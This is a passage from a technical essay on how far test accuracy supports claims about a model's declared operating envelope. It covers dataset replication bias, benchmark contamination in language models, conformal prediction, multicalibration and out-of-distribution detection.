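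That difference is hard to see. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old pictures and on the new ones that models misclassified most often. An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), added half of the new pictures to the training set and retrained one network. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. The researchers took this as evidence against a large difference between the sets, but 1,010 extra pictures may be too few to have much effect when added to 50,000.

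### Pictures that more people recognise

ImageNet's makers had kept a picture only if a convincing majority of workers agreed that it showed the intended object. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who select a picture its selection frequency. Each worker saw the name of a class and a grid of 48 pictures, and ticked those that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each picture.

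The team built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of pictures. The first matched the original's mix of selection frequencies in each class. The second used pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the third used the ten most-selected pictures in each class. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers.

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
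|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most-selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 kinds of object, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. A declared envelope based on the source of the photographs and the kinds of object would include all three sets.

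The maker couldn't fix this by adding selection frequency to the envelope. Workers can only vote on a picture once they know which class to look for, so a user would need the right answer before checking the condition. The portable X-ray example had the same problem with the diagnosis.

### How matching made the copy harder

The first row of the table is puzzling because the models did much worse on the matched pictures than on the originals, even though the matched pictures had a slightly higher average frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to the matching itself.

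Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people in general who would select a picture. Suppose this true share is 90% for clear pictures and 50% for unclear ones. Suppose also that 20% of the pictures in a Flickr pool are clear, compared with 80% in the original test set, which someone has already filtered. Among the pool's pictures that got exactly eight votes out of ten, nearly half are unclear ones that happened to get extra votes, and the average true share is about 71%. Among the original set's pictures with eight votes, almost all are clear, and the average is about 88%. A researcher who matches pictures by vote count therefore replaces clearer pictures with less clear ones, even though the votes contain no systematic error.

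More votes per picture reduce the bias but never fully remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the copy is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. The intended distribution has weight n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of votes per picture and α and β set the shape of the pool's distribution. With α = β = 2 and ten votes per picture, the unfiltered pool still makes up 29% of the mixture.

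To test the explanation, the team collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the copies, so the copies were indeed less clear. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the new workers passed a quality screen. The team also rebuilt the test set from the first study's votes. Using five votes per picture instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is correct.

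They then reweighted the new pictures to match the original's selection frequencies. Without any correction for noise in the 40 votes, this shrank the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. About 70% of the drop therefore came from a property that the first team had listed and tried to control.

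The rest of the drop has several possible causes. Some workers tick more pictures than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years, and the original pictures have passed both the old and new standards, while the copies have passed only the new one. Tuning to the old test could be another cause. After the correction, the line relating new scores to old ones has a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer models no longer clearly gain more on the copy.

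The two teams agree that accuracy depends strongly on selection frequency. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to classifiers that cannot cope with slightly harder pictures, even in a careful copy, while Engstrom and colleagues attribute it to a copying method that made the pictures harder without anyone noticing. Both can be right, since the models did fail on those pictures. But under the second explanation, the ImageNet result is much weaker evidence that accuracy collapses when every stated condition holds. That explanation does not account for the CIFAR-10 drops, because that copy did not rely on workers' votes.

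The same bias could affect an ordinary envelope. Suppose a scan reader's envelope requires a score of at least 8 out of 10 from a noisy automatic check of image quality. A hospital with many poor scans would let more of them through by chance than the hospital where the maker ran its tests. Both hospitals would comply with the envelope, but the model would probably do worse at the first.

### Right answers marked wrong

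Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) that much of the ImageNet drop comes from the scoring. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, but only one of them counts as correct. By their count, about 48% of the new pictures and 16% of the originals have more than one valid label.

Across 315 classifiers, accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than a point. A stricter measure, based on how many of a picture's valid labels the model ranks highest, gave drops of 0 to 6 points. Some difference remained even between pictures with the same number of labels.

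However, the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. An earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set found much closer shares, 34.4% and 30.0%. If the labellers of the new set were more generous with labels, accepting all of them would overstate the models' accuracy on that set. The corrections by Anzaku's and Engstrom's teams may also overlap, since a crowded picture may get fewer votes for any one object, so adding them together could overcorrect.

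### The missing half of a recipe

A closer copy exists for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but published only 10,000, and the rest were later lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the published digits to a government archive and reconstructed the other 50,000. A small network got 0.82% of the published test digits wrong and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones, about a third more errors, although the difference is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

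The original paper describes the selection of the digits in some detail, but following that description produced one zero too many and one eight too few. The paper also gives little detail about how to crop and resize the images. By comparing their attempts with the published digits, Yadav and Bottou discovered an undocumented rounding error in the original software that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. A network trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test.

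### When old scores predict new ones

If every model's accuracies on the old and new data lie on the same line, a buyer could estimate a new product's drop from the drops of earlier ones, without knowing what caused them. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how often such lines appear, using more than 3,000 trained models and many pairs of old and new data.

Accuracy was measured on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. An accuracy a becomes Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. On this scale, the fit to a straight line, measured by R² (1 is perfect), was 0.996 for the ImageNet copy, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken several years after the training pictures. Changing a model's size,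 training time or number of training examples usually moved it along the line rather than off it.

A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how a line can arise. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ). If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

a = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

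A new test set has a different μ and σ, so for every classifier

Φ⁻¹(a_new) = u · Φ⁻¹(a_old) + v,

with the same u and v. For example, u = 1 and v = −0.4 lower a 95% classifier to about 89%, but a 75% classifier to about 61%. The same extra difficulty costs the weaker model more than twice as many points. The line depends on all the classifiers finding the same pictures hard.

Models with similar accuracy on familiar data don't always have similar accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images in which a model must recognise breast cancer that has spread, and its new test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. These differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so the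 seed-to-seed variation described earlier can't fully explain them.

Random pixel noise also broke the linear trend on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. When the team used noise whose pixels varied together as they do in real CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their mathematical analysis of simple classifiers, in which the trend holds under a shift in a random direction but can fail if the shift changes the shape of the data's variation, or if someone chooses the shift to hurt particular models.

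The relation can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on the old test data can do worse on new data. Shortcuts can have the same effect.

Even without the right answers for its new data, a buyer may be able to check whether models' accuracies on the old and new data follow a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracies follow a strong line, the rates at which pairs of models agree follow nearly the same one. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a strong line. A hospital could run several models on its own unlabelled scans, and if their agreement rates were scattered, it would have reason not to rely on published scores. But it would need several models for the same task, and their scores on the old data.

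### Rebuilt tests for language models

Language models learn from web text that may include the test questions and their answers. A drop in accuracy on new questions can then mean that a model had memorised the old ones, rather than that conditions were missing from a description.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, so the new set was no harder for them.

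Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. On the copy of ImageNet's test set, by contrast, every model lost accuracy. If the GSM1k problems had been harder in some unlisted way, the leading models would probably have lost some accuracy too. The drops on GSM1k therefore seem to come mostly from how particular models were built.

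Memorisation was only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the old text a relatively low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar material or chosen the version that did best on GSM8k. Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. The accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

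A control can also separate familiarity from difficulty. *VeRA* (2026) describes tests of 16 models on fresh variants of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 14.2 points on variants of a widely circulated set from 2024, but by only about one point on variants of an equally hard, little-known set rewritten the same way. Familiarity with the published problems best explains the difference of about 13 points.

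Recent models sometimes reproduce test questions they have memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which had not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other questions from the same tests, with the official answers. It reproduced 96.3% of one set of programming problems and 80.1% of GSM8k, compared with 9.1% and 0.8% for a DeepSeek model. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those problems without having memorised them.

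The researchers also gave two newer models altered versions of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks were harder, since there was no control like the one in *VeRA*. There is more direct evidence about Kimi. One task in another test asks for a four-part harmony, and a hidden check requires each voice to stay within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the instructions contained none of them.

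Finding a benchmark question on the web doesn't show that a model has memorized it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in a large collection of training text. Yet none of four base models tested could reproduce more than 6.9% of MMLU with the answers.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles people posted online. All nine did worse on puzzles posted after the cutoff date than on those from 2020 or earlier, with drops ranging from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. The cause is unclear. The models may have seen the older puzzles in training, or the newest ones may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more.

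People can also serve as a control. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares people with older question-answering models on new questions about passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. People's scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively, while the models' scores fell much more on two of the three sources. Memorisation alone can't explain those losses, since the paper reports no sign that the models had overfitted the original test. An envelope declared as "English prose" would include all three sources.

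### What this means for a declared envelope

If a model has memorised its test set, its score is unreliable evidence for the declared envelope. The maker can largely solve this by testing on unpublished cases. Adding conditions to the envelope would not help, because the model was never as competent as the score suggested.

Differences between the cases are harder to deal with, because even a completely private test can contain them. The ImageNet copies show that an accuracy figure can depend heavily on how someone chose the cases, even when source, subject and period match. They don't provide a standard amount to subtract from other products' accuracy figures. "Flickr photographs of 1,000 kinds of object" is a much looser description than the runway detector's landing cone, and a tighter description might leave less room for such differences. The half-pixel error in MNIST suggests that even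 a very uniform collection can contain some.

Comparisons between products may carry over to new test data better than the accuracy figures themselves. Yadav and Bottou point out that two classifiers tested on the same digits are affected by the same chance variation in the sample, so a much smaller difference between them is meaningful. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), rewording the questions changed language models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. A hospital choosing between two scan-reading products might therefore trust a published ranking more than either published accuracy, though the Camelyon17 results are a reason to check even the ranking on the hospital's own cases.

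## What can be guaranteed for a described group of cases

If a maker avoids these problems by drawing its test cases at random from the cases that will arise in use, the test result supports a claim about the average over those cases, but still not about each one.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. A network checks camera images for the sign. Once trained, it always gives the same output for the same image, so it is either always right or always wrong on that image. Every e(x) in the earlier formula for the error rate is therefore 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in which images occur.

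In the example, the safety assessment allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight, averaged over all flights. An aircraft that passes the same badly lit sign every morning could have a far higher failure rate, and the average would still be correct.

### One patient in several groups

Suppose a program that reads medical scans is tested, and it makes errors on 50 of the 1,000 patients scanned on Canon machines (5%) and 40 of the 200 patients over 75 (20%). A doctor has an 80-year-old patient scanned on a Canon machine. Only 20 patients in the test belonged to both groups. From the two group totals alone, the doctor can't tell how many of those 20 the program got right, which could be any number from 0 to 20.

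The probability of an event can depend on how we classify it, and often no classification is clearly the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

The doctor could look for a narrower group, but Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that a group whose members match one person in every way is empty. To get enough cases to measure, someone has to decide which differences to ignore. Whoever declares an operating envelope makes that decision in advance for every patient.

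### How many test cases a cell needs

If a model's error rate in a cell is p, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent cases from that cell is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if a model makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The 59 training runs mentioned earlier come from the same calculation. Establishing Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 this way would take about 15,000 flights without a failure.

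The table shows how many error-free cases a maker needs in total if each attribute has four values and every cell must meet the limit separately.

| Attributes | Cells | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 236 | 11,980 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,776 | 191,680 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 241,664 | 12,267,520 |

These totals are optimistic. They assume the maker can collect equal numbers of cases from every cell. If one case in 100,000 falls in a certain cell, the maker would have to collect about 300 million cases at random to get 3,000 from that cell. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 video frames from one drive don't count as 3,000 cases. A single error in a cell raises the requirement there from about 3,000 cases to about 4,700. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would make at least one error in about a quarter of the cells.

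Each limit also has its own 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all 4,096 limits hold at once, a simple correction raises the total to about 46 million cases.

If a maker assumes that each attribute adds a fixed amount to the error rate, six attributes with four values each require 19 numbers instead of 4,096. But this assumption fails for the invented model that did worst on rainy nights. Adding the separate effects of rain and darkness predicts an error rate of 5% on those nights, while the actual rate is 13%.

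A cell that meets the limit can still contain a pocket of cases that the model always gets wrong. If the pocket makes up one case in 2,000, the cell's error rate is 0.05%, which is within the limit.

### Conformal prediction

A maker who promises less needs far fewer cases. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of possible answers large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version using the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

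The maker trains a model on some of the patients and holds out others, say 99. It then calculates the size of the model's error for each of the 99 and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the 95th smallest. If that is 4 mmHg, the range for each new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg. In general, with n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the maker takes the error at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

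If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The argument works for any model and any distribution of patients, but not if the new patients come from a different mix. A poor model will produce wide ranges.

The 95% is again an average. As Barber and colleagues note, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as it is right often enough for older ones. A 95% guarantee allows this if patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total.

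### Why the guarantee cannot cover every group

Earlier work showed that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each exact input. If the inputs vary continuously, no two patients are identical, so the data contain no information about how outcomes vary at one exact input. Any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients, however anyone defines the group. With δ = 10%, an easy way to meet it is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. These miss 0.5% of patients, so even if all the misses fall in one group containing a tenth of the patients, the ranges miss only 5% of that group.

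Their theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. Let L(q) be the shortest average length that would cover a share q of outcomes if someone knew the true distribution. If the inputs vary continuously, any method that meets the requirement for all distributions has

average length ≥ min over c from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1 the right side is L(1 − αδ), the length of the 99.5% ranges. Smaller values of c cover methods that give even wider ranges to most patients and an empty range to a few at random. If the model's errors follow the same bell curve for all patients, giving some patients empty ranges doesn't help, and the ranges must be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges. For groups as small as 1% of patients, they must be about 78% wider.

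The proof starts with the tenth of patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict. They aren't a group in the required sense, because membership depends on the outcome as well as the input. The proof therefore draws a very long list of patients from the real population and marks the hard ones. No two patients on the list share the same input, so the input alone identifies the hard ones. If the list is treated as the whole population, the hard patients are a proper group, and the method must cover 95% of them. A small sample from a long enough list almost never contains the same patient twice, so it is practically indistinguishable from a sample of the real population. The method must therefore also cover 95% of the hard patients in the real population. Because it can miss only 5% of the hardest tenth, its ranges must be wide.

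The argument is shorter for a fixed model whose answers are either right or wrong. If the model errs on 5% of cases, a group containing all the errors and an equal number of right answers makes up 10% of cases and has an error rate of 50%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in every possible group of that size, the model's overall error rate must be at most 0.5%.

Nobody could describe a group made up of the model's errors without already knowing where those errors were. A patient is more likely to care about people of similar age with similar scans, so it makes sense to limit the guarantee to a list of groups.

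The list of groups must not be too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, they prove that with n data points, a list that can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every way is as bad as having no list. For example, ball-shaped neighbourhoods in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. For colour pictures with 150,528 values each, usefully promising coverage in every such neighbourhood would therefore take more than about 75,000 data points. Separate cells have a very small VC dimension however many there are, so the difficulty with cells is getting enough cases in each one.

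### Guarantees for a chosen list of groups

If the groups are non-overlapping cells, a maker can run conformal prediction separately in each. Each cell needs at least 19 held-out cases to get a finite 95% range, so 4,096 cells need about 78,000. That is far fewer than 12 million, but the method gives only ranges, which may be too wide to use. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, warn that dividing a small or moderate sample finely may not give useful ranges.

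Overlapping groups need a different method. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) studies predicted probabilities, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. The same mathematics applies to the chance that a scan reader is wrong about a patient. A predictor is multicalibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates, within a tolerance α, in every group on a chosen list.

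Their algorithm for a simpler condition, that the average prediction in each group be close to the group's true rate, works as follows:

1. Predict 50% for everyone.
2. For each group on the list, compare the average prediction with the rate measured in the data.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in the group by the difference, keeping all predictions between 0% and 100%.
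4. Repeat until no group needs a shift.

The table below shows 300 invented patients, 100 in each column. The measured error rate is 10% for Canon scans and 20% for patients over 75, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points.

| | Canon, 75 or under | Canon, over 75 | Other scanner, over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lower all Canon predictions by 40 points | 10% | 10% | 50% |
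| Lower all over-75 predictions by 10 points | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Raise all Canon predictions by 5 points | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| Possible true error rates | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The predictions now average 10% for Canon scans and 22.5% for patients over 75, which meets the condition for both groups, so the algorithm stops. But it predicts 5% for patients over 75 with Canon scans, when the true rate could be 20%. If the maker adds that combination to the list and has enough cases to measure it, the algorithm will correct the prediction, but other differences within the combination can remain.

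The algorithm always stops, because each shift brings the predictions closer overall to the true probabilities. If the smallest group makes up a share γ of all cases, the number of shifts is at most on the order of 1/(α²γ). The full version checks the members at each predicted value separately. For a list of |C| groups, it needs a number of labelled cases on the order of

log|C| / (α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2)).

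The number of examples the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply for small groups and tight tolerances. The upper bound on that number includes a factor of 1/α^(11/2), which is about 3 × 10¹⁶ when the tolerance α is 0.1 percentage points. Testing a few important cells directly would be far more practical at that level. The running time also grows with the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this entirely. Multicalibration causes almost no loss of accuracy.

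Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend conformal prediction to overlapping groups. Their method gives each group its own adjustment to the width of the range, and a patient in several groups gets the sum of their adjustments. It fits these adjustments to the held-out errors and includes the new patient in the fit, trying out possible values for the unknown error. For a list of |G| groups and n held-out cases, the coverage in a group that makes up a share P of cases is at least 1 − α. If the errors vary continuously, it is also at most

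1 − α + |G| / ((n + 1) · P).

With 20 groups, 10,000 held-out cases and a target of 90%, a group containing 5% of cases would get between 90% and 94%. Adding irrelevant attributes widened the ranges in the paper's simulations.

Gibbs and colleagues also tested the method on microscope images of cells. The model had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received, and the images came from experiments that differed slightly even when laboratories repeated the same procedure. With a target of 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction gave very uneven coverage across experiments, while the new method performed well on all of them. Since a new image might come without a record of its experiment, they trained another model to estimate which experiment it came from and used those estimates in place of fixed groups. But the held-out images and the test images came from the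 same 14 experiments, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on images from a new experiment.

Lee and Ren offer a compromise for makers who want to protect many small neighbourhoods without listing them. They average the miss rate over each neighbourhood and limit the root mean square of these local rates. If the limit is 10%, at most 4% of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 50% or higher, whereas a 10% limit on the ordinary average would allow up to 20%. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it allows some neighbourhoods with high miss rates and doesn't identify them. The local average can also hide a high miss rate in a pocket much smaller than a neighbourhood.

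### When two models disagree

A maker can also use disagreement between models to find groups that belong on the list. Roth and Tolbert describe a method for two models that predict probabilities and match the data on every listed group, but still often disagree about individuals. The maker groups the people for whom model A's prediction is more than 5 percentage points higher than model B's into one set, and those for whom it is more than 5 points lower into another. In each set, the models' average predictions differ by more than 5 points, so at least one must be more than 2.5 points from the true rate. The maker measures that rate in the larger set, corrects whichever model is wrong, and repeats the process.

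Each correction lowers the model's squared error, so the process must end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that making two reasonably good models agree within 5 points on 95% of people takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, although these figures leave out constants in the formulas. The process could help reduce the differences between training runs described earlier. Models that agree can both be wrong, however, and Roth and Tolbert stress that no amount of data can determine the probability for one individual.

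### Models that may decline to answer

All these guarantees assume that the new cases resemble the held-out ones, at least within each group. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the model abstain. Its algorithm receives labelled training cases and the unlabelled cases it must judge, which an adversary may have chosen with full knowledge of the system. It guarantees a low rate of wrong answers on the unlabelled cases and a low rate of abstention on cases like the training data.

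For example, suppose a sensor works within a single unbroken range of temperatures, and a model predicts whether it will work at a given temperature. Tests show that the sensor works at 5 °C and 30 °C and fails at −10 °C and 45 °C. It must then work at 20 °C and fail at 50 °C, but it may or may not work at 40 °C, so the model abstains there. The model's answers are correct whatever temperatures it is given. But at a site where it is always 40 °C, the model never answers. The guarantee allows this because it limits abstention only for familiar cases.

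It also requires the true rule to belong to a known family with a bounded VC dimension, such as "an unbroken range". Nobody knows a simple family that contains the true rule for recognising a lung nodule, and the family of all rules a large network can represent is probably too rich for the guarantee to be practical. Out-of-distribution detectors also reject unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly don't make such assumptions and so don't offer such guarantees.

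In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm compares a batch of unlabelled new cases with the training data and either accepts the whole batch, with a guarantee of low error on it, or rejects it. It must accept batches that come from the training distribution. A hospital could in principle run such a check before switching on a product. But the known fast algorithms mostly handle simple rules, such as a flat boundary between two classes, and assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a bell curve. If the algorithm rejects a batch, the hospital also has no model it can rely on for those cases, even if the old one would have worked.

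The sensor example depends on knowing that the working range has no gaps. Otherwise, a sensor that works at 5 °C and 30 °C could still fail at 20 °C. Similarly, a maker with enough representative cases can guarantee a model's average performance on "Canon scans of patients over 75" without understanding how the model works. But the maker can't rule out frequent failures on some subset of those scans without a further assumption about how scans and errors are related.

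## Envelopes drawn from the data by out-of-distribution detection

A maker who assumes that a model is right on inputs that resemble its training data doesn't need to describe the permitted conditions in words. Out-of-distribution detection can instead measure how closely each new input resembles the training data and reject inputs that differ too much. The resulting boundary can follow the data much more finely than a list of attributes can, and a monitor can apply it to every case in use. Its value as an envelope depends on how well resemblance predicts correct answers and on how much people need an envelope they can read.

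### Four measures of familiarity

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel value. Most image detectors therefore compare inputs in feature space, using the list of numbers that the network computes for each input in one of its last layers. Let z be the list for a new input x, and z₁ to zₙ the lists for the n training examples.

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a cloud of points with a centre. For each class c, the computer averages the training lists to get the centre μ_c. It also calculates a matrix Σ that records how widely the points spread around their centres in each direction. The score is

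M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Dividing by the spread makes 4 units in a direction where the points typically vary by 2 count the same as 2 units in a direction where they vary by 1.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the k-th closest stored training list, so it needs no centres. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example.

In kernel density estimation, the computer places a small hill on every training point and adds up their heights at z:

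p(x) = K(z − z₁) + K(z − z₂) + … + K(z − zₙ),

where K is the shape of the hill. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, turn this into a score:

d(x) = 1 − p(x) / (highest p at any training point).

They use hills with a limited width, so d is exactly 1 wherever no hill reaches.

The energy score uses the raw scores f_j(x) that a classifier gives to each class j before it converts them into probabilities:

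E(x) = −ln Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Classifiers tend to give at least one class a high raw score on familiar inputs, which makes the energy E strongly negative. Raw scores of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of −8.0, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 give −2.4. But scores of 8, 8 and 0 give −8.7, which counts as the most familiar of the three even though two classes tie for the top score. Confidence, a simpler score, is the probability of the most likely class. It is 99.9%, 67% and 50% for these three inputs, so it ranks the third one last.

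Each score also needs a limit. The usual method is to score held-out familiar cases and choose the value α₉₅ that 95% of them don't exceed. The envelope is then

{ x : s(x) ≤ α₉₅ },

where s is any of the scores, with the sign of confidence reversed so that higher always means less familiar. This limit fixes the share of familiar cases that the monitor rejects, regardless of how many the model gets wrong. If the model is right on 99% of familiar cases, at least four out of five of the familiar cases it rejects are ones the model would have got right.

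### A ring of training points

The choice of score can matter a lot. Suppose each input is two numbers, and the training set is twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their average is the centre of the circle, and each coordinate has a variance of ½, so a point at distance r from the centre has a Mahalanobis score of r²/½, or 2r². For the density score, let each hill have height 1 − (distance/0.6)² out to a distance of 0.6, and zero beyond that.

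Each limit comes from scoring every training point against the other eleven. By symmetry, all twelve points get the same score, so each limit accepts all of them instead of 95%.

| | Mahalanobis | Distance to nearest training point | Density score d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2.7 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Centre of the circle | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Point 0.3 outside the circle, next to a training point | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

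The Mahalanobis score accepts the empty centre as the most familiar point and rejects the point next to the data. The other two scores do the opposite. Real detectors usually fit one centre per class, so this failure can occur only when the points in a class form a bent or hollow shape. A convex hull would also include the empty centre, which is one reason Schultz and colleagues prefer density.

### Materials that chemists call unrelated

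Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset. The materials models predict how easily impurity atoms move through metals, how strong a steel is, how much radiation embrittles steel, and the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Their inputs are tables of properties, which suit density estimation better than pixels do.

The team first checked the score against chemical knowledge. For steel strength, a chemist would consider copper alloys, aluminium alloys and some distant iron alloys unrelated to the training set. At the best cutoff, the monitor accepted 98% of the related steels and practically none of these alloys. The separation was essentially perfect for irradiated steels. For a training set of copper-based superconductors, the monitor accepted 98% of that family, and 94% of the materials it accepted belonged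 to the family.

Impurities in metals were harder. Noble gases were far from the training data, as the team expected, but the lanthanides, a group of heavy metals, were closer than expected. At the best cutoff, a chemist would call only 64% of the accepted materials related. Raising that share to 95% required rejecting 80% of the related materials.

These results support written envelopes, at least in this field. If the groups that chemists can name also lie far apart in the data, a phrase such as "steels, but not copper alloys" marks nearly the same boundary as the one computed from the data. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the models' inputs include properties of the chemical elements, which chemists also use to group materials. The steel test was also fairly easy, with only 15 unrelated alloys, most of them very different from the training steels.

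The score predicted the error on a single material less well. The team called a prediction acceptable if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean, which is a lenient standard. They tried four kinds of model on each of the five collections, and in all 20 combinations the score carried some information about which predictions were acceptable. For one model of impurities, 57% of all predictions were acceptable, compared with 96% of those the monitor accepted. But in 7 of the 20 combinations, the cutoff with the best overall score accepted nearly every prediction, so it did not raise the share of acceptable predictions.

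Average error was much easier to predict. When Schultz and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by distance and calculated each band's error, a cutoff on d separated the acceptable bands from the others perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. They warn that choosing the cutoff on the same bands may make this result look better than it is. Still, distance seems to be like the attributes in a written envelope, in that it is a better guide to a group's error rate than to any one case.

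The score was also less useful under a stricter standard. On the artificial data, 93% of the predictions that the monitor accepted from one model were within the original, lenient error limit. When the team cut that limit to a hundredth of its size and chose a new cutoff, only 19% of the accepted predictions were within it. The score could identify very bad predictions but couldn't reliably distinguish excellent ones from good ones.

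### Operating conditions recovered from records

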